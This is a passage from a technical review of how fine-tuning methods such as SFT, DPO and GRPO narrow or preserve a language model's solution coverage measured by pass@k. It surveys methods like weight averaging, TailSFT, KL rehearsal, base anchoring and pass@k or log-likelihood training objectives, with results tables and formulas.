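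*EliteReplay* (2026) instead sorts correct solutions by strategy and measures retention, the share of the base model's correct strategies that the tuned model still uses. This comes closer to what people mean by preserving a model's range, but somebody has to decide what counts as a separate strategy. Retention also covers only questions for which the base model found at least two correct strategies.

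A similar restriction applies to a measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which separates the variety of a model's correct solutions from its accuracy. The measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem. With 32 samples, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces two or more correct answers only 4% of the time. The measure therefore usually leaves out the problems that a model rarely solves, and most of the dispute about coverage depends on those problems.

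## Keeping or recovering coverage during tuning

Suppose a starting checkpoint solves a problem once in fifty attempts, and the tuned model then fails it 256 times in a row. The tuned model may have lost the solution, or it may still be able to write it but rarely start that way. Pass@k can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures how often correct answers appear under one way of sampling. Changing the sampling without changing the weights is a better test. If correct answers return, training had only made them harder to sample. PlanSearch, for example, got solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that 200 ordinary samples had missed.

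Developers can usually keep more coverage during tuning by training for fewer steps or penalising change from the original model more heavily, but they often give up some pass@1. A method escapes this trade-off only if it achieves a better combination of coverage and pass@1 than these simple adjustments can.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to make a tuned model's samples more varied is to raise the temperature. But this affects every token, while the extra variety may be needed at only one choice. Suppose only one method solves a problem, and the model picks it 1% of the time. The method takes 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the solution, so the model solves the problem in 0.9% of samples. If each choice is between two options, a temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of picking the right method to 4.5%, but it also raises the chance of a mistake at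 each step to 1%. The success rate rises only to 1.6%. With 300 steps instead of 100, the higher temperature would lower the success rate from 0.7% to 0.2%.

Experiments also suggest that adjusting the temperature recovers only part of the lost coverage. In Yue and colleagues' entropy-matching test, the tuned model still had lower pass@k than its base model at large k. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* sampled a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B model at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and found the highest pass@256 at 0.6, the original setting. Zhou predicts that no temperature will bring back a kind of answer if training has pushed its probability close to zero, but has not tested this directly.

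Pass@k misses some of the coverage that remains after tuning because samples often repeat the same answer. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, estimated that a fine-tuned Gemma model's four most probable distinct answers would include the correct one 83% of the time on GSM8K. The best pass@4 with ordinary sampling methods was 67%, because several of the four samples often gave the same answer. The 83% is a limit rather than a practical score, since finding a model's most probable answers takes many samples.

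### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues' main experiments concern SFT, which can reduce coverage before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning begins. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics questions with worked solutions. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The models increasingly repeated the same sequence of calculations for a question, as well as the same answer.

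Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT raised pass@16 on mathematics problems. The two results are compatible if SFT first teaches a model new solutions and later, with repetition, narrows what it has learned. The size of the effect also depends on the model and data. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 reasoning examples, pass@16 and pass@32 never fell but rose more slowly, while pass@1 kept improving at a steady rate.

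Their remedy is to average the weights of two checkpoints from the same run:

w = δ × w_early + (1 − δ) × w_late.

Here w_early is usually the checkpoint after the first epoch, and δ is normally one half. For suitable values of δ, the averaged model beat the late checkpoint on pass@1 and the early one on pass@k. It also beat the late checkpoint by 5% to 7% on MATH500 when voting or a reward model chose the answer, so the extra coverage was useful in practice. GRPO starting from the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than GRPO starting from an early or late checkpoint.

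Dang and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Let m be the average failure rate of a single sample, which they call the bias, and let v be the variance of the success probability p across problems. The average of (1 − p)² is then m² + v. Jensen's inequality gives, for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the mean failure rate but increased the variance in success probability across problems, because the probabilities moved towards either 0 or 1. Sampling at a high temperature raised the mean failure rate and reduced the variance. Averaging model weights lowered both.

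The formula is exact at k = 2, but for larger k it gives only an upper limit, which can move in the opposite direction from pass@k. In the earlier example with problems A and B, tuning raises the limit on pass@10 from 0.84 to 0.97 but lowers pass@10 itself from 0.69 to 0.50. Variance usefully describes what SFT does to these models, but at large k, pass@k depends on how many problems have a success probability near 0.

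The recovery also does not prove that the late checkpoint had kept the missing solutions, since half of every weight in the average comes from the early checkpoint. Averaging does not always improve both scores, either. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) averaged two reinforcement-learning checkpoints, one trained for pass@1 and one for pass@8. Intermediate mixtures traced a smooth curve between a high pass@1 and a high pass@100, so a developer could choose a balance between them.

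### Borrowing a few tokens from the tuned model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* combines a base model with its GRPO-trained version during generation. At each position, the procedure compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, it uses the tuned model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. In the third row, a random 92% of whole answers come from the tuned model and the rest from the base model, which gives the same pass@1 as combining the models token by token.

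| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Mixture of whole answers | 19.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

Borrowing tokens kept over 90% of the gain in pass@1 and raised pass@256 to 6 points above the tuned model's (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11 points). The lead over the base model was about as large, but its interval included zero. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with a pass@256 of 72.5% for borrowed tokens and 66.8% for the tuned model.

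The tuned model's better decisions can therefore be at least partly separated from its loss of variety. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the tuned model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. The procedure has to run both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute. Because the base model writes most of the text, the result does not show that the tuned model could still reach those solutions by itself.

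### Adjusting entropy during preference tuning

Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose as a way to control variety separately from the pull towards the starting checkpoint, splits the KL divergence into two terms:

Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The first term on the right is the negative of the model's entropy. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives answers that the starting checkpoint considers likely. The standard objective multiplies both by β. Soft Preference Learning multiplies the first by α and the second by β, and so maximises

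Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − α log π(y)].

Except for a constant, this equals −α times the KL divergence between π and

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α) / Z.

The optimum is therefore π*, which is the ordinary optimum for RLHF and DPO when α equals β. Otherwise, π* is that ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β acts like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. A developer can train towards π* by changing one coefficient in the DPO loss.

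In the earlier example with three geometry problems, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 lowers pass@1 at the optimum from 0.66 to 0.63 and raises pass@10 from 0.72 to 0.90.

Slocum and colleagues point out that applying a temperature to whole answers never changes their order, so the best answer stays the most likely. That does not guarantee good samples. Suppose a model gives one good answer with probability 0.9 and a thousand bad ones with probability 0.0001 each. At a whole-answer temperature of 2, the good answer is still the most likely, but its probability falls to about 0.09. If the method degrades text less than ordinary temperature does, part of the reason may be that it trains on pairs of mostly fluent answers, which leave out most of the possible bad ones.

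Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on mathematics by training a Mistral-7B model, already put through SFT, on a general preference dataset. They sorted 200 GSM8K problems and 200 MATH problems by difficulty and drew 128 samples for each problem. Ordinary DPO at temperature 1 did best on easy and medium problems. On hard ones, it led with one sample but fell behind as the number of samples grew. With 128 samples on hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning led DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. DPO at a temperature of 1.2 did poorly almost everywhere, while Soft Preference Learning with α/β at 1.2 still did fairly well.

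Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same objective but mostly used it to reduce entropy. Their method, H-DPO, has a single setting that corresponds to α/β. They argue that the ordinary KL penalty can lead a model to put probability on answers that fall between two good kinds, where the starting checkpoint had little, and that lowering entropy concentrates the probability on one of the good kinds.

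Omura and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and trained it three times at each setting. With α/β at 0.9, average accuracy on GSM8K was 28.8%, versus 26.4% for DPO, although individual runs varied by about two points. Lower entropy improved pass@k on GSM8K overall, even when they tried several sampling temperatures for each model. DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5 for most values of k, while the model trained with α/β at 0.8 did best at a temperature of 1 when k was large. On HumanEval, reducing entropy made little difference at large k, and beyond k = 100 the model trained with α/β at 1.1 did better than DPO.

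The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because more entropy helped on hard problems with many samples, while less entropy helped on GSM8K as a whole, which consists largely of easier problems. DPO also worked best at a temperature of 0.5, which suggests that the model was already too random for most of GSM8K. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) similarly found that training base models for high entropy did not by itself improve pass@k, and that training for precision worked better on mathematics and code. The best amount of entropy depends on the task and on k, so maximising entropy won't necessarily give a high pass@k.

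### Fine-tuning on what the model has not yet learned

TailSFT changes which examples a model learns from during SFT. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, start from the observation that ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of answers the model can already produce easily. This can take probability away from other useful answers. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Before training, record the loss of every example answer under the starting checkpoint. The loss is the average negative log-probability of its tokens.
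2. For each batch, measure how far each answer's loss has fallen since then.
3. Skip a set fraction of the batch, the answers whose loss has fallen most, and train on the rest.

A simpler rule would skip every answer whose probability had passed a fixed threshold. But this pushes common and rare answers towards the same probability and can erase the starting checkpoint's information about which answers are better. Malladi and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their relative rule can always be tuned to match or beat both ordinary SFT and the best fixed threshold on a technical measure of coverage. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right tuning.

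They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets, and made 18 comparisons with ordinary SFT. Pass@16 rose in 15 of them. Pass@1 also rose in nine of those 15, but fell in the other six. Both measures fell in the remaining three comparisons. The table shows some of these results.

| Benchmark (training data) | Pass@1, SFT | Pass@1, TailSFT | Pass@16, SFT | Pass@16, TailSFT |
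|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 3.7% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| CruxEval-O (BigCode) | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| MBPP+ (BigCode) | 53.0% | 51.4% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| HumanEval+ (OpenCodeInstruct) | 54.8% | 51.9% | 86.0% | 83.2% |

Formatting errors may account for part of the largest gain, which is on CruxEval-O. The model has to predict the output of a short program, and a pass@1 of 4% is surprisingly low for a model that solves half of MBPP+.

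The stronger evidence for TailSFT comes from the next stage of training, where Malladi and colleagues ran GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint in five matched comparisons. Final pass@1 was 1.2 to 3.9 points higher from the TailSFT checkpoint in all five, and final pass@16 was higher in four and about equal in the fifth. On MBPP+, the TailSFT checkpoints had started with lower pass@1 each time. GRPO training used only four samples per problem, so a model with higher coverage was more likely to produce a correct answer to reinforce. A checkpoint with slightly lower single-sample accuracy after SFT can therefore score higher on both measures after GRPO.

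### Rehearsing old answers during RLVR

The KL penalty in standard RLVR, which researchers usually call the reverse KL, does little to protect rare correct answers. The forward KL,

Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π(y)),

weights answers by the starting checkpoint's probabilities instead of the tuned model's. If a correct answer falls from a probability of 0.01 to one in a million, and the other answers share what it loses, the forward KL is about 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the reverse KL. It grows without limit as the answer's probability goes to zero.

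Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use this property to protect coverage. They draw eight answers to each training problem from the starting checkpoint. Problems with at least six or seven correct answers, depending on the model, go into a rehearsal set. Training rehearses the checkpoint's correct answers to those problems and uses rewards, without any penalty, on the rest. With the forward KL, rehearsal is essentially SFT on those correct answers. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far the trained model and the starting checkpoint are from their average.

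The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries in the language SQL. The single-answer score is greedy accuracy.

| | Greedy | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 42.4% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| JS with rehearsal | 62.8% | 70.5% | 72.4% |
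| JS, rehearsing and rewarding all problems | 57.4% | 73.1% | 76.6% |

Rehearsal improved on GRPO in both relevant columns, but most versions still had a lower pass@16 than the starting checkpoint. The exception used every training problem for both rehearsal and rewards. Li and colleagues advise against it because its greedy accuracy is below GRPO's, but it is the only version in the table that improved on the starting checkpoint in every column, gaining 15 points in greedy accuracy and 1.6 in pass@16.

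On mathematics, the effect of GRPO depended on the model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% before training to 67.7% after GRPO, and to 70.7% with JS rehearsal. The Llama model fell from 55.1% to 51.8% after GRPO, but only to 54.2% with JS rehearsal.

The benefit was clearest on tasks outside the training data. Li and colleagues tested the models trained on SQL on six mathematics benchmarks. The starting checkpoint averaged 60.4%, compared with 52.4% for GRPO, 48.5% for the reverse KL and 61.0% for the forward KL. Training on old SQL answers evidently helped preserve mathematical coverage, which fits the explanation that updates on one kind of problem interfere with others through shared parameters.

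It is less certain that the direction of the KL divergence is what matters. On BIRD, the forward and reverse versions performed almost equally at k = 16. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports Li and colleagues with a theoretical argument. If the target is the starting checkpoint's distribution with all wrong answers removed, the reverse KL from that target is infinite for any model that can still make a mistake, while the forward KL is usually finite. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept entropy too high.

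A forward KL protects whatever its target contains. In Li and colleagues' method, the target is the starting checkpoint, so the forward KL protects what the model already does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reverse KL preserves old knowledge better, but it is comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, which minimises a forward KL to new data. Covering that data can pull probability away from what the model used to do, so the two claims are compatible.

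Strengthening the usual reverse KL penalty preserves coverage less reliably than choosing which solutions to preserve. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* compared this penalty with replay, in which a model trains again on correct solutions it found earlier. With a heavy penalty (β = 0.3), a half-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@8 of 82.5% on one task, slightly above the 79.7% for replay. On another task, it reached 20.7% with the same penalty and 81.6% with replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its theoretical analysis finds that the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but the penalty can prevent a weak model from learning.

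### Protecting problems the model rarely solves

Zhou instead protects coverage on the hardest problems, using a method called per-problem base anchoring. It draws eight answers to each training problem from the starting checkpoint. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem with ordinary GRPO. If none is, the model receives no reward updates from that problem, only a KL penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint's answers to it. Redrawing the answers every 100 steps reduces the chance that a problem is treated the wrong way for the whole run because of one unlucky sample.

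Eight samples are a crude test. Problems that the starting checkpoint solves 5% of the time are usually protected, as are problems it can't solve at all. About 70% of the training problems were protected at any time. But the test adds only about 1% to the number of answers generated in training.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B and three training runs for each method.

| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
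|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% | 75.6% | 97.8% |

On Omni-MATH, anchoring raised pass@1 by about 4 points and pass@256 by about 5, with gains in every run. On the boundary problems, where GRPO had lowered pass@256 by 39 points, the anchored models gained 1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

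Zhou also tried simpler alternatives to anchoring, with one run each. Ordinary GRPO scored 25.0% at pass@1 and 68.4% at pass@256, and anchoring scored 28.8% and 73.2%. A KL penalty on all problems scored 23.8% and 70.3%, and an entropy bonus scored 22.9% and 70.8%, so both recovered some coverage but lowered pass@1. Stopping after 300 steps left pass@1 unchanged and gave a pass@256 of 70.2%. Removing the protected problems from training gave 26.7% and 70.5%, so part of the benefit came from not training on them and part from the anchor.

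The anchor uses the same direction of KL divergence that Li and colleagues blame for lost coverage (Zhou calls it the forward KL, but most researchers call it the reverse). Its success suggests that applying a penalty to the right problems can matter more than the penalty's direction. But the anchor can't bring back an answer that the model has already stopped giving, so it has to act from the beginning of training. The evidence comes from one model on two mathematics benchmarks, so the result needs replication.

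### Which methods improve both scores

Each row of the table compares a method with the ordinary form of tuning that it modifies or replaces.

| Method | Compared with | Single answer | Several or many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Late SFT checkpoint | Higher | Higher, up to k = 32 |
| Borrowed tokens, AIME | GRPO | −0.8 points | +6.1 points at k = 256 |
| Soft Preference Learning, hard GSM8K | DPO | Lower | +10% at k = 128 |
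| H-DPO with less entropy, GSM8K | DPO | +2.4 points | Higher overall |
| TailSFT, 18 comparisons | SFT | Higher in 9 | Higher in 15, at k = 16 |
| JS rehearsal, BIRD | GRPO | +4.3 points | +4.7 points at k = 16 |
| Base anchoring, Omni-MATH | GRPO | +3.9 points | +4.7 points at k = 256 |

Weight averaging and base anchoring have the best evidence of avoiding the trade-off between coverage and single-answer accuracy, because their developers also compared them with simple adjustments such as a higher temperature or a shorter run. JS rehearsal beat both GRPO and an ordinary KL penalty on BIRD, though its lead over the penalty at k = 16 was only 0.6 points. Soft Preference Learning still made the trade-off, but it lost less quality than a higher temperature did. TailSFT also made the trade-off in a third of its comparisons, and its more consistent benefit appeared only after GRPO. H-DPO's gain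 in single-answer accuracy on GSM8K is too close to the variation between runs to show whether it avoids the trade-off.

These results make it unlikely that tuning must reduce coverage, at least for the small models used in most of the experiments. The evidence is weakest for preference tuning, where the two methods were compared with DPO but neither comparison establishes how much coverage DPO had removed.

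Preserving coverage is also different from adding ability. If a tuned model solves the same problems as its starting checkpoint at k = 256, training has kept the checkpoint's coverage and made some of its successes more reliable. Even a higher pass@256 may only mean that rare successes have become more common. Zhou does not claim that anchoring finds new kinds of solution. On problems that the starting checkpoint essentially could not solve, the anchored models found no more correct answers than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

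## Training directly for success in many attempts

Ordinary verifiable-reward training maximises pass@1, and any change in pass@k is a side effect. Several research groups have instead trained models to maximise pass@k itself. Their experiments all check answers automatically, so they provide no direct evidence about human preferences.

### The weight on each problem

Training moves a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small step raises the objective fastest. Let ∇p be the gradient of one problem's success probability. The gradient of pass@k is ∇p multiplied by the slope of the pass@k curve:

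k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

On a single problem, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k therefore point in the same direction and differ only in weight. With k = 8, the weight is about 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. It exceeds 1, the weight under pass@1, only for problems that the model solves less than about 26% of the time.

A problem with a large weight may still produce a small update. In Nguyen and colleagues' simple model, a problem's contribution to ordinary training is proportional to p(1 − p), so its contribution to pass@k training is proportional to kp(1 − p)^k, which is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). The largest contribution therefore comes from problems that the model solves half the time when training for pass@1, and one time in nine when training for pass@8.

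### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate this gradient without knowing p. The model draws n answers to a problem, of which c are correct, and n is at least k. Every possible group of k answers earns a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and each member of the group receives that reward. Averaged over all groups, an answer's reward is

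- k/n if the answer is correct
- (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1)] if it is wrong.

The factor k/n is the share of groups that include a given answer. Every group that includes a correct answer succeeds. A group that includes a given wrong answer succeeds only if at least one of the other k − 1 members is correct, and the expression in square brackets is the share of that answer's groups that succeed. The gradient estimate is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Each group of k alone would give an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient, so the average over all groups is also unbiased.

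Wrong answers thus get some credit when they are grouped with correct ones. With 16 answers and k = 8, if only one answer is correct, it gets 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.23. If four are correct, each wrong answer gets 0.47, so the update hardly favours the correct ones.

This estimate is noisy, so in their experiments Walder and Karkhanis subtract the reward each group would have received without the answer being scored. An answer then gets credit only for groups in which it is the only correct one. A single correct answer among 16 still gets 0.5, but each of four correct answers gets only 0.06, and wrong answers get 0.

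Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained with 16 samples per problem and different values of k. The table shows Llama's results on HumanEval after training on MBPP.

| Training goal | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 67.4% | 67.5% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Pass@2 | 64.9% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| Pass@4 | 64.3% | 68.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
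| Pass@8 | 63.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 79.3% |

The best score in each column comes from training for that column's k, or for the nearest k available. Across both models, in mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points.

Some of the smaller differences must be noise. For any model, doubling the number of samples can add at most twice as much as the previous doubling did, but in the top row, going from one sample to two adds 0.1 points and going from two to four adds 1.8. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1 point, so the general pattern is better supported than the exact match between training k and test k.

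Walder and Karkhanis avoided the drop in pass@1 by lowering k during training. They trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. For every k above 1, the final model had a higher pass@k than a model trained the ordinary way.

Credit for rescued groups is never negative, so this method never directly penalises a wrong answer. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this adds avoidable noise. Their alternative subtracts the success rate of the groups that exclude an answer from the success rate of the groups that include it. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it gets +1 and each wrong answer gets about −0.07, so the 16 values add up to zero. They trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than with the original method for Qwen2.5-Math-7B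 and 2.4% higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive on pass@k when k was very small.

### Training for pass@k first and pass@1 second

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived nearly the same method in a different way. They first divided a problem's answers into separate groups of k and rewarded each group that contained a success. To get more groups from the same answers, they then drew overlapping groups at random. Finally, they calculated the average over all possible groups exactly, which removed the noise from choosing groups. Takashiro and colleagues show that the final version differs from their own only in scale, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the group rewards, much as GRPO does with individual rewards.

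With 32 samples per problem, ordinary training puts the most total weight on problems where half the answers are correct, while Pass@8 training puts the most on problems where a quarter are correct.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also tested whether switching to ordinary training after pass@k training could turn a higher pass@k into a higher pass@1. They trained two Qwen2.5 instruct models on logic puzzles and a version of ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL on problems with images. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k.

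| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% | 62.9% / 76.4% |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% | 63.7% / 78.9% |
| Pass@k only | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% | 63.0% / 80.0% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% | 64.4% / 80.7% |

The two-stage training gave the best scores on both measures for all three models. The gain was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, and much of it came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. This suggests that pass@k training helped the smaller model overcome a difficulty that the larger one could overcome without it. But none of the models in the table had two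 rounds of pass@1 training, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from changing the goal and how much from adding a second stage.

The researchers conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1. All three models did at least as well on pass@1 as their starting checkpoints, but the 32-billion-parameter model and Seed1.5-VL each scored 0.7 points lower than they did with ordinary training.

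### Combining many values of k

A developer who trains for pass@8 has to choose the 8, and the resulting objective almost ignores problems that the model usually solves. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both difficulties by maximising the logarithm of the success probability. For p above zero,

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so taking gradients on both sides gives

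∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Maximising log p therefore trains for every pass@k at once, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. Since ∇log p equals ∇p/p, the full sum weights each problem's ∇p by 1/p, and the first T terms weight it by (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

| Training goal | Weight at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
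| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| First 16 terms of log p | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

GRPO's weight rises again on easy problems because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all answers are correct. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the loss of coverage when the training data contain many easy problems.

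MaxRL needs only a small change to ordinary training. The model draws N answers to each problem and averages the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct ones, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of by N. If no answer is correct, the problem contributes nothing. If at least one is correct, the average has an expected value of ∇p/p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected update is exactly the first N terms of the sum. In ordinary training, extra samples only make the estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

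The version used in practice also subtracts the average gradient over all N answers, which reduces noise. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of +15 and each wrong answer gets −1. GRPO would give weights of +3.9 and −0.26.

Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 math problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same result.

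In a longer run, a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, was trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs. With GRPO, pass@1 peaked after about 10 epochs. With MaxRL, it rose more slowly at first but overtook GRPO's after about 30 epochs and was still improving at the end. MaxRL's pass@k was above the starting checkpoint's for much of the run, while GRPO's fell far below it.

By contrast, *ANCORA* (2026), which presents another method for training on verifiable problems, compared the two ways of scaling rewards in early runs and found no large or consistent difference in final performance. The paper describes these runs as exploratory, not as a controlled comparison.

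### When no sample succeeds

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, November 2025) argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing how much a model explores but unsuitable as a training goal. For any one problem, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight, so it adds no new search direction. The weight depends on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. When p is close to 0, where exploration is most needed, the weight is near its maximum of k, but the sampled answers are probably all wrong and the estimated gradient is zero. When p is close to 1, the weight approaches zero, leaving little signal to make the model more reliable.

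The first part of the objection is correct, because the estimators above, like GRPO, provide no learning signal from a batch with no successes. Unbiased estimates have the same problem, because they are correct only on average, and that average includes rare batches with large updates that a training run may never sample.

Training for pass@k can help with hard problems. Walder and Karkhanis trained models on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. With the ordinary goal, learning stalled, and Gemma2-9B had found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles by the end, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. On held-out puzzles, the ordinary goal gave a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2%, while training for pass@8 gave 26.7% and 44.5%. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The model evidently solved some of these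 puzzles occasionally, and giving those successes more weight led to more successes.

Tajwar and colleagues report a milder effect of the same kind. MaxRL produced at least one correct answer to a larger share of training problems than GRPO, and the gap lasted as training continued. MaxRL also addresses the second part of the objection, because its weight approaches 1 on problems the model nearly always solves.

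Yu's objection is strongest on problems with almost no successes to reinforce. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *POPE* by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for pass@k on problems it had failed in all 128 long attempts. This made no more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k consistently gave worse results.

Qu and colleagues say that pass@k training gives credit to wrong answers, which narrows the difference between them and a rare correct one. Whether the difference narrows depends on how the formula is scaled. In the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues, the weight on a single correct answer among 16 falls from 3.9 at k = 1 to 1.0 at k = 8. In Walder and Karkhanis's first formula, which has no such scaling, the difference between the correct answer and the wrong ones grows from 0.06 to 0.27 over the same range. Chen, Qin and colleagues also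 found that training slows as k increases and that a higher learning rate largely fixes this. Some of the harm from large k in Qu and colleagues' experiment could therefore come from updates that were too small, although raising the learning rate does not help when every sample fails.

In that case, it helps to give the model a way to obtain a first success. Qu and colleagues add the opening of a human-written solution to some copies of each hard problem and let the model work out the rest. The model learns from its own continuations, and some of what it learns carries over to the same problems without the hint. Another option is to draw more samples for the problems that need them. *SERA* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of samples among problems when training towards log p.

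### How training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Training for either pass@1 or pass@k can reduce the other, even though their gradients point the same way on each problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this conflict to interference between problems, which matters once their gradients are averaged. Training for pass@k gives hard problems much more weight, so if their gradients oppose those of easy problems, the average can change direction. Yu's point that pass@k offers no new direction is therefore true of each problem but not of the whole training set.

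Let g(x) be the gradient ∇p for problem x, and let G be the average of g(x) over all problems, which is the gradient of pass@1. The dot product a(x) = g(x)·G measures whether improving problem x also improves pass@1. With w(x) = k(1 − p(x))^(k−1), a small step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 if

the average of w(x) a(x) is below 0.

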